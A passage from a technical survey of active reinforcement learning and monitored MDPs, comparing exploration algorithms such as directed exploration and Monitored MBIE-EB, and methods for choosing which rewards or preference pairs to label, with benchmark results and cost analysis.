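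More frequent rewards wouldn't solve this. Parisi and colleagues also consider a corridor in which every empty square gives a visible penalty that grows with the distance to the large coin. The optimistic agent still takes the small coin, because that ends the penalties sooner.

The button also rules out Krueger and colleagues' fix of using a separate rule to decide when to query. The agent has to walk to the button, so it can't decide whether to query without also deciding where to go.

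### Going to the least-visited pair

Parisi and colleagues' remedy, directed exploration, ignores rewards altogether while the agent explores. At each step t, the agent does the following:

1. It finds the joint state-action with the lowest visit count N and makes it the goal. Moving right with monitoring on and moving right with it off have separate counts. A fixed order breaks ties, so the agent keeps the same goal until it gets there.
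2. It calculates log t / N for that goal.
3. If the result is above a threshold, it takes a step towards the goal. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q-value.

The ratio is infinite while any state-action pair has a count of zero, so the agent begins by trying every pair at least once. Later the counts grow much faster than log t, and the agent spends more and more of its time exploiting.

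The agent learns a successor function for each possible goal, which is the expected discounted number of future visits to that goal. It learns this with ordinary Q-learning on an artificial task that gives a reward of 1 for each visit to the goal and 0 otherwise. If moves always have the same result, taking the action with the highest value leads to the goal by the shortest path, because any delay reduces the value. The agent always knows whether it has reached the goal, so it always observes the artificial reward. Because the successor functions are inaccurate at first, the agent also takes some random actions, but fewer as training continues.

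In the corridor, pushing the button starts with a count of zero, so the agent eventually pushes it. Taking each coin with monitoring on also has a count of zero, so the agent takes both, sees rewards of 0.1 and 1, and enters them in its reward model. From then on, its Q-values are higher for the large coin, even with monitoring off.

Parisi and colleagues prove that this works in the long run. Suppose the agent can reach any goal from any state in at most D steps on average. It can set out for a particular goal only while that goal's count is below log t divided by the threshold, which limits the number of trips. The expected number of exploring steps up to time t is therefore less than

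(number of joint state-actions) × D × (log t / threshold + 1),

which is a shrinking fraction of t. Every count still grows without limit, so the Q-values converge to the correct ones and the agent's behaviour to the best policy. For a Mon-MDP, the proof requires that:

- the numbers of states and actions are finite;
- the agent can get from any joint state to any other;
- every environment reward is visible in at least one joint state and action;
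- the monitor is truthful.

The theorem doesn't say how many steps the agent needs before its policy is good.

### Tests with five monitors

Parisi and colleagues tested directed exploration in eight small environments, with each of the five monitors and with all rewards visible, running each combination 100 times. Most environments were grids with a large coin worth 1 and small coins worth 0.1 as distractions. The comparison methods included an optimistic Q-learner, a version with upper confidence bounds and a plain epsilon-greedy learner, all with a reward model.

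When all rewards were visible and moves were predictable, the optimistic agent did best. With the monitors, only directed exploration found the best policy in the vast majority of runs in every environment. Its lead was smallest in River Swim, where a current often pushes the agent back and the best reward is far upstream, and there it was not significantly better than the others. In one run of River Swim with a button, it visited every joint state-action pair at least 374 times in 40,000 steps, while the other agents never tried some of the pairs in which monitoring was on.

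The optimistic agent did badly even with the random monitor, where observing rewards carries no penalty, so query penalties can't explain the result. Parisi and colleagues attribute it to the reward model, whose entries start as random guesses between −0.1 and 0.1. The first time the agent takes the large coin, there is an even chance that the reward stays hidden. If it does, the agent uses a guess close to zero in place of the real reward of 1. In most of the environments the learning rate was 1, so this single guess completely replaced the optimistic estimate, and the agent had little reason to return. If it had stayed optimistic until it saw the reward, it would have needed two visits on average.

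### The cost of visiting everything

Directed exploration ignores the cost and value of observations. It visits state-actions with and without a query about equally often, so with the ask monitor it queries on about half of its steps. In a 6×6 grid called Empty, it made about 7,500 queries in 15,000 training steps, at a total cost of 1,500. The shortest route to the large coin takes 11 steps, so an agent that knew this route from the start could have collected only about 1,360 coins in that time. Most of the queries were unnecessary, because the grid has 180 environment state-actions with fixed rewards, and querying each one once would have revealed every reward at a total cost of 36.

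The published scores don't include these costs, because Parisi and colleagues paused training at intervals and scored only the greedy policy. An agent that learns the best policy therefore gets the top score regardless of its costs during training, even if its return, as measured in active reinforcement learning, is lower than that of an agent that never queried.

The agent was also far from finishing its exploration. With the threshold of 0.01 used in the tests, it starts to exploit only after visiting every joint state-action pair at least 100·ln t times. Empty with the ask monitor has 360 such pairs, so this takes at least 470,000 steps.

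Larger monitors make the method even slower. With four experts, Empty has 2,880 joint state-actions. The agent needs a successor function for each one, and each function is a table of 2,880 entries, which makes 8.3 million entries in all.

### Monitored MBIE-EB

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* presents an algorithm that returns to optimism but adds two corrections. It extends MBIE-EB (model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus), an optimistic planning algorithm for ordinary MDPs. In a Mon-MDP, the basic score of a joint action is

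average observed r_E + b₁/√N_seen + average r_M + b₂/√N_monitor + b₃/√N_joint.

N_seen counts how often the agent has seen the reward for this environment state-action pair. Visits that end in ⊥ don't count, so an unseen reward keeps its bonus. N_monitor counts how often the agent has taken this monitor action in this monitor state, and N_joint counts how often it has taken this joint action in this joint state.

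The first bonus leads the agent to places with uncertain rewards, but it doesn't encourage the agent to query those rewards. N_seen depends only on the environment, so the bonus is the same for moving right with a query and moving right without one. Once the agent is there, querying still looks worse than not querying, by the size of the query penalty.

Only the other two bonuses can favour a query. If the agent has rarely asked, N_monitor and N_joint are low for asking, so both bonuses are high. They reflect uncertainty about the monitor's reward and the next state, so the agent asks to learn what asking does and sees the environment reward as a by-product. In the theory, these bonuses are large enough to make the agent try every joint action many times. In the experiments, the constants were only 0.0005, with a factor that grows slowly over time. Even after a million visits to a state,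 the two bonuses total less than 0.01, far below the query cost of 0.2.

If the agent knows the monitor in advance, as it does in active reinforcement learning, it has nothing to learn about how querying works. In the version of the algorithm for known monitors, none of the bonuses in this score depends on the monitor action, so a plan based on the score would never include a query, just as in the general argument against optimism.

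### Rewards that nobody can see

The basic score also fails if some rewards are never visible. N_seen then stays at zero for those rewards, and the agent keeps returning to a reward it can't see. The first correction makes the agent pessimistic about unseen rewards. Until the agent has seen a reward, the plan replaces that reward's average and bonus with the lowest reward possible in the environment.

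If a reward is never visible, the agent cannot learn from experience whether it is high or low. The agent therefore aims for the minimax policy, the one that would be best if every never-visible reward had its lowest possible value. If every reward is visible somewhere, this is simply the best policy.

Suppose an agent can go right to a snake worth −10, up to some gold worth 0.1, or left to something it can never see, which is either another snake or a treasure worth 1. The minimax policy takes the gold, which is safe but misses the treasure if it is there. An agent whose prior gives treasure a 99 per cent chance would expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89 from going left. The Bayesian approach of Krueger and colleagues would use a good prior where one is available, while the minimax goal ignores it.

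A pessimistic agent, which assumes the worst about unseen rewards, may never try to observe them. Pessimism is particularly harmful if a query reveals the reward only one time in twenty, because after a few failed queries the agent would avoid a reward that it could have observed by querying more.

### A second learner that seeks observations

The other correction is to set aside some episodes for observing. In these the agent follows a separate plan, in which the score of a joint action is

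(an upper bound on the chance of seeing the reward, if the agent has never seen it) + b₄/√N_joint.

This score includes neither the environment's rewards nor the monitor's, so the agent plans as if queries carried no penalty. The observing episodes therefore make it ask reliably.

After n failed attempts, the upper bound is 1 − e^(−k/n), where k sets the level of confidence. With k = 3, it is 0.95 after one failure, 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after a hundred. The agent gives up gradually, and it learns the same way that acting without a query never reveals anything. Once it sees a reward, the first term disappears for that environment state-action, whatever the monitor action. Any further observations then depend on the small count bonus. One observation is enough when each reward is a fixed number, as in most of the tests, but noisy rewards need many.

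In the experiments, the number of observing episodes among the first k was log k to the base 1.005. This formula gives more than k until k reaches about 1,460, so almost every episode up to that point is an observing one. After 10,000 episodes, there have been about 1,850 observing episodes. Like the threshold in directed exploration, this schedule does not depend on the query cost.

Tests of simpler versions of the algorithm on Bottleneck, a grid in which some squares give a reward of −10, show what each correction contributes. When the agent could see all the rewards, optimism alone did as well as the full algorithm. This is consistent with the argument against optimism because that version gives an action a fixed high value until the agent has seen its reward, whether or not the action includes a query. The query cost isn't subtracted from that value, so querying and not querying tie,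 and an agent that breaks ties at random soon queries.

When the reward on the squares worth −10 was always hidden, the purely optimistic agent never stopped visiting them. A version with pessimism but no observing episodes avoided them and found the minimax policy when monitoring always revealed the other rewards, but it failed when monitoring revealed them only 5 per cent of the time.

### The bound and the benchmarks

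Directed exploration comes with a guarantee only in the limit, while Monitored MBIE-EB has a bound on the number of steps. With high probability, its policy is within ε of the minimax value at all but about

S·A·H / (ε³·(1 − γ)⁵·ρ)

steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. S and A are the numbers of joint states and joint actions, H is the longest possible episode, and ρ is the lowest non-zero probability with which the monitor reveals a reward. This form applies when 1/ρ is larger than S. Otherwise S takes the place of 1/ρ, because learning the transitions is then the harder part. A lower bound for a simpler bandit problem shows that the dependence on 1/ρ is essentially unavoidable.

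The values in the bound include the monitor's rewards, so a step counts as bad if the agent is following a policy that makes many needless queries. In this respect, the theorem is closer to the aims of active reinforcement learning than the tests are. But the bound is too large to predict real training times. For Empty with the ask monitor, 50-step episodes, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it is about 6 × 10¹⁸ steps.

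In practice the algorithm learns much faster than that. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* compares it with directed exploration on 48 benchmarks, which combine the eight environments of Parisi and colleagues with each monitor and with full visibility. Monitored MBIE-EB did significantly better on 43 and about equally well on the other five. Its constants were tuned by hand for each environment. The scores again come from test episodes without exploration, so they don't show which agent paid less for its observations.

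In Bottleneck with a button and squares whose reward of −10 was never visible, Monitored MBIE-EB found the minimax policy, even when monitoring revealed the other rewards only 5 per cent of the time. The directed exploration agent kept walking onto the bad squares because its reward model started with random values close to zero and never received data to correct them. If these values start at −10, directed exploration also converges to the minimax policy, but more slowly, especially with larger monitors.

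Knowing the monitor in advance also helped. In Bottleneck with 5 per cent visibility, an agent with a correct model of the monitor needed about 30 per cent fewer steps. It did not have to estimate its chances of seeing a reward and could concentrate on actions that might reveal one.

### Beyond small tables

Both algorithms count visits to every joint state-action, which is impossible in large environments. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, replaced tables with neural networks. Their agent waters eight plants in a 10×10 room with more than 10²¹ possible states. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant, and loses 1 for watering a wet one and 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. One network learns to predict rewards using only those the agent has seen, and a second learns Q-values from the predictions.

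When the agent could ask to see a reward at a penalty of 0.2, it quickly learned to stop asking and came close to the best possible return. An agent that counted unseen rewards (⊥) as zero kept asking all the time. An agent that skipped updates when it couldn't see the reward learned to ask whenever it watered a plant. However, Mohammedalamen and Bowling used epsilon-greedy exploration, so the agent made its early queries at random. The experiment shows that a network can learn when to stop asking, but not which rewards are worth asking to see.

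Networks can also estimate rewards that are never visible. In another test, the agent saw rewards only in the left half of the room. A tabular algorithm cannot solve this problem, because the rewards on the right could be anything. The network generalized from plants on the left to plants on the right, and the agent earned about the same in both halves.

The same kind of guess went wrong when the right half also contained cacti. Watering a cactus gives a reward of −1, but the agent never saw this penalty and watered cacti about as often as plants. Mohammedalamen and Bowling measure such mistakes by dividing the network's average squared error on hidden rewards by its error on visible ones. The ratio was 1.004 without cacti and more than two billion with them. Predicting 1 for a reward of −1 gives a squared error of only 4, so the second ratio is large mostly because the error on visible rewards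 was so small.

To make the agent more careful, the method trains 500 reward networks from different random starting points. Networks that agree about familiar objects often disagree about new ones. The training procedure repeatedly draws ten of the networks and improves the policy against the average of the worst five, or against the single worst. This is less extreme than assuming the lowest possible reward for everything unseen.

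In the final test, the agent could see the results of watering both ordinary plants and cacti in the left half, while the right half also contained unfamiliar types of plant. An agent with the ordinary reward model watered one of these types about four times per episode, more often than it watered the ordinary plants on the left. Both cautious policies watered that type about 80 per cent less often and watered ordinary plants 16 to 30 per cent more often. This caution depends on the networks disagreeing, so if they all wrongly predicted a high reward for watering a new plant, the agent would still water it.

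## Choosing which experience to label with rewards

Often an agent's experience is already recorded, or easy to produce, and only labeling it with rewards is expensive. For example, a program can propose billions of molecules as possible drugs, but testing one takes weeks of laboratory work and thousands of dollars. The problem is then to choose which parts of the data to label.

Choosing which past experience to label removes much of what makes active reinforcement learning hard. The algorithm can label any past step, so the agent doesn't have to go to a state, or accept a poor reward there, to find out what the state is worth. There is also usually a fixed label budget instead of a price per label, so the algorithm decides which rewards to see but not how many. A reward is still worth seeing only if it could change the policy.

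### The reward selection problem

*Which Rewards Matter?* starts from a data set of steps, each with a state, an action and the next state, but no reward. At most B states can be labelled, and labelling a state reveals the reward of every recorded step that starts there. Q-learning then learns a policy from the data, with every unlabelled reward set to zero. The aim is to choose the B states that give this policy the highest expected return.

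Three simple rules choose states without any knowledge of the rewards beforehand:

- Visitation sampling picks states at random, in proportion to how often they occur in the data.
- Uniform sampling gives every state the same chance.
- Guided sampling starts like visitation sampling. As labels come in, it shifts towards states that lead directly to the one with the highest Q-value so far.

A stronger rule, greedy selection, relies on an evaluator that measures the return of any finished policy. In each round, it tries labeling each remaining state, trains a policy for each choice, and keeps the state that raises the return most. With 16 states and five labels, this takes 70 evaluations, while an exhaustive search would take 4,368. Greedy selection matched exhaustive search in all six of the paper's small environments. However, it doesn't save labels in the environment where it makes the choice,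 because its first round uses the reward of every state. Its main use is to show how good a choice of labels can be.

### Six small environments and four games

In Graph and Tree, the agent earns a reward at every step. In CliffWalk, each step gives a reward of −1, and falling off the cliff gives a far larger negative reward. TwoRooms has two 5×5 rooms joined by a narrow doorway, with a reward of 1 at a goal in the second room and 0 everywhere else. TwoRooms-Trap adds six squares that end the episode with a reward of −100. Frozen Lake is a grid with holes in the ice. The data came from a policy that followed an expert about half the time and otherwise acted at random. The next table gives average returns when 30 per cent of the states have reward labels.

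| Environment | Best choice of labels | Guided | Visitation | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 8.0 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| Tree | 17.8 | 12.8 | 11.8 | 10.3 |
| CliffWalk | −84 | −370 | −463 | −1,275 |
| TwoRooms | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| TwoRooms-Trap | 1.0 | −46 | −47 | −29 |

Visitation sampling beats uniform sampling in the first three environments, where every step has a reward, and loses in the other three, where few steps do. *Which Rewards Matter?* attributes the TwoRooms result to the doorway, which rarely appears in the data and therefore needs to be labelled early. This can't be the whole explanation, because the doorway's reward is zero, so labelling it doesn't change the zero-filled data.

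The squares next to the goal are a more likely cause. With budgets of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent, the return under uniform sampling is 0.26, 0.53, 0.72, 0.91 and 0.99. The chance of labelling at least one of two particular squares at those budgets is 0.19, 0.51, 0.75, 0.91 and 0.99. The returns are close to these chances, as we would expect if two squares lead into the goal and a label on either is enough. The squares next to the goal are far from the start, so visitation sampling tends to reach them late.

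The four larger tests were simplified Atari games. In Breakout, visitation sampling did better than uniform sampling at every budget. Few of the game's distinct states give rewards, but those states appear often in the data. With about 15 per cent of the states labelled, visitation sampling captured six times as much reward as uniform sampling. Guided sampling scored 17.4 with 45 per cent of the states labelled, compared with 17.8 with all of them labelled. In Asterix, it scored 24.0 with 45 per cent labelled and needed 90 per cent to come close to the fully labelled score of about 35.

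The best label sets had three patterns in common:

- They included states that keep the agent on the most rewarding paths. In Graph, the goal came first.
- Where moves could go wrong, as in Tree, they also included states near those paths, from which the agent can recover.
- They included traps and other penalties early, even with small budgets.

### Common states and unavoidable rewards

The success of visitation sampling is consistent with the rule that unavoidable state-actions need no query, because a state that is common in the data may still be avoidable. Since the data came partly from an expert, common states often lie on good paths that a worse policy would miss.

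A label here also reveals more than a query in active reinforcement learning, because it gives the reward of every recorded action in a state, not just one. All chess games start from the same position, but their first moves vary, so that position would be worth labelling if different first moves earned different rewards.

When rewards are unavoidable, visitation sampling wastes labels. In the three-state Late Fork, every episode passes through each state once, so a single label has a one in three chance of landing on the fork. In the long-Y, which has ten corridor states before the two tips, the first label has a one in eleven chance of landing on a tip.

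Filling in zeros for unlabeled rewards gives the learner another reason to label common states. Suppose one route gives a reward of 1 at each of ten steps, another yields 2 in total, and only the second has labels. An agent whose prior mean for each unseen reward is 0.5 would expect 5 from the first route and take it. A learner that fills in zeros would expect 0 from the first route and take the second. It needs labels on the first route to choose correctly, even if those rewards are easy to predict. Filling in zeros is harmless only for unavoidable rewards, because it lowers the estimated return of every policy by the same amount.

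### What zero filling does

If no reward is negative, zero is a cautious guess for an unlabelled reward, and the learner heads for rewards it has seen. If rewards can be negative, guessing zero can make a harmful step look harmless, which is one reason to label penalties early. In CliffWalk, it also hides the small penalty for each unlabelled step. With labels on 70 per cent of the states, visitation sampling gave a return of −100 in every run. An agent that wandered for 100 steps without falling or reaching the goal would get exactly this return, so the learner was probably staying where it assumed the reward was zero. The paper also allows unlabelled rewards to be filled in with the lowest possible value. This would remove the incentive to stay there, but the learner would then avoid good unlabelled steps too.

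*Which Rewards Matter?* also tests a rule that doesn't guess missing rewards. The agent learns Q-values only for labelled states and copies the data-collecting policy elsewhere. In CliffWalk with 10 per cent of the states labelled, this raised the return of guided sampling from −1,249 to −414. In TwoRooms with half of them labelled, it cut the return of uniform sampling from 0.72 to 0.04. This suggests that a few labels help so much in TwoRooms largely because zero is the right guess for almost every square.

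### Keeping the labels to predict other rewards

Three of the paper's four authors later replaced the zeros with predictions. In Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, the learner keeps its labels, fits a reward model to them and uses deliberately low predictions for the other steps. Their theorem limits the shortfall from the best policy to the sum of two terms. One comes from gaps in the recorded experience. The other is proportional to

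√(average squared uncertainty about the rewards that the best policy collects).

Labels can reduce only the second term, but the first can matter a lot. In the Breakout tests in *Which Rewards Matter?*, with every reward labelled, data from the expert alone led to a score of 5.6, data from a policy that followed the expert 30 per cent of the time led to 17.8, and purely random data led to 0.8. Whoever collects the data therefore has to do the exploring.

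If every state-action has its own separate reward, and the model's regularization constant is 1, the squared uncertainty after n labels is 1/(n + 1). One more label then lowers the average by

(share of its time that the best policy spends there) / ((n + 1)(n + 2)).

A first label is worth 0.05 in a state where the best policy spends a tenth of its time, and 0.005 in one where it spends a hundredth. The best policy is unknown, so Zhang and colleagues use the current policy to estimate which states are valuable. Their method, SURE, labels uncertain rewards at states from which the agent can reach valuable states. They report that few labels are enough to perform nearly as well as with full labelling in a variety of environments.

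The theorem still doesn't single out the rewards that could change the choice of policy. In Late Fork, it gives uncertainty about the two corridor rewards as much weight as uncertainty about the better branch. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier method, information-directed reward learning, that comes closer to the value of information. It selects the feedback that best separates the returns of the leading candidate policies, and unavoidable rewards cancel out in that comparison. But it gathers this feedback online rather than from a fixed data set.

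### Asking a crowd about uncertain actions

Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that sees its ordinary rewards without requesting them and can also ask people whether an action was right or wrong. After an episode, it asks about the actions whose chance of being the best is most uncertain. It also estimates how reliable each person is, so it can learn even from people who are usually wrong by treating their answers as evidence for the opposite.

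The tests used four simulated raters who were right 90, 80, 60 and 30 per cent of the time. In one test, the agent controlled insulin doses for virtual diabetes patients. The next table shows the percentage of training time that blood glucose stayed in the healthy range.

| Virtual patient | No feedback | Random questions | Most uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7 | 49.5 | 54.4 |
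| Adolescent | 45.7 | 69.6 | 75.6 |
| Adult | 60.6 | 80.4 | 88.6 |

Most of the gain came from having any feedback, and choosing the questions added another five to eight points. The choice made almost no difference in Taxi, a grid game with many good routes. It helped most on a Frozen Lake map where the agent had to pass through particular gates. Erskine and colleagues suggest that when several actions are about equally good, the agent is uncertain which is best, but an answer does little to improve its choices. Their rule doesn't account for this, because it measures uncertainty about which action is best and not how much worse a wrong choice would be.

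### Preference labels for language models

Developers often train language models on comparisons, in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers to a prompt. Answers are easy to generate, so the developer can produce many and choose which pairs to have labeled.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute et al., 2026) generates sixteen answers to each prompt and uses 100 small reward networks to predict the outcome of every possible comparison. It then requests a label for the pair on which the networks disagree most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, its 9-billion-parameter model did as well as one trained on 200,000 labels in the usual way, where all the answers come from the original model. A third version, which chose pairs at random but updated the model as labels arrived, also did much better than the usual method, so choosing pairs by disagreement accounts for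 only part of the tenfold reduction in labels. The raters were simulated, and the thousandfold reduction projected for a million labels is an extrapolation.

Disagreement isn't always a good guide to which answers to label. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of choosing pairs of answers. The answers came from 30 language models, and another model judged them. The next table shows how much the resulting labels improved a fine-tuned model's average score on four benchmarks and a reward model's score on a separate test.

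| Choice of pair | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers likely to be the best (Thompson sampling) | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Largest gap in quality, on optimistic estimates | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Large model's answer against a small model's, no judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |

For fine-tuning, choosing uncertain comparisons did worse than picking pairs at random. Melikidze and colleagues explain that a model learns more from a pair with a clear difference in quality than from two good answers of similar quality. Their two methods that look for such differences gave better results with 5,000 to 10,000 labels than random pairs did with 60,000. But the method in the last row used no labels at all and did best on these benchmarks, though it did badly for reward models and with other training algorithms.

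*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little or no benefit from selection in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The method chose prompts on which the model was uncertain, then pairs with a large predicted difference. It rarely beat random choice, and each round took about 20 times as long. The one clear benefit was stability. One small model lost an average of 12 points on general benchmarks with random pairs and almost none with selected ones.

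Differences in the range of answers may explain part of the disagreement. Melikidze and colleagues could choose answers from 30 models of very different quality, while Oh and colleagues took every answer from the model being trained, so even random pairs were informative. But Asghari's team also used a single model, and Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule. *ActiveDPO* (2025) notes that selection methods tend to perform similarly with larger models and very noisy data.

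Better rules for choosing what to label may also exist. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that standard criteria from experimental design don't suit comparisons, and report that their algorithms need fewer labels than existing methods. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) instead trains a simple classifier on a language model's internal activations with a few hundred labels, then uses it to label the rest. This takes a hundredth of the usual number of annotations, although language models did almost all of the evaluation.

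### Uncertainty, return and price

The methods differ in how closely their choice of labels is tied to later return.

| Method | What it seeks | Limit on labels |
|---|---|---|
| Visitation sampling | Common states | Fixed budget |
| Guided sampling | States that lead to high value | Fixed budget |
| Greedy selection | The largest measured rise in return | Fixed budget |
| SURE | Uncertain rewards on the way to high value | Fixed budget |
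| Erskine and colleagues | Uncertain actions | Fixed number per round of questions |
| Asghari and colleagues | Comparisons with uncertain outcomes | One per prompt |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Large gaps in quality | One per prompt |

None of these methods subtracts the cost of a label from the return, so they give no basis for deciding when to stop labelling. The Breakout data contain 13,731 distinct states, so labelling each further 15 per cent takes about 2,060 labels. Under guided sampling, going from 15 to 30 per cent raises the score by 7.0 points per game, and going on to 45 per cent adds 3.3. If a label costs one point, the first increase recovers its cost after about 300 games and the second after about 630. Going on to 60 per cent adds only 0.2 points, which is within the margin of error, and even if that gain were real, recovering the cost would take roughly 10,000 games.
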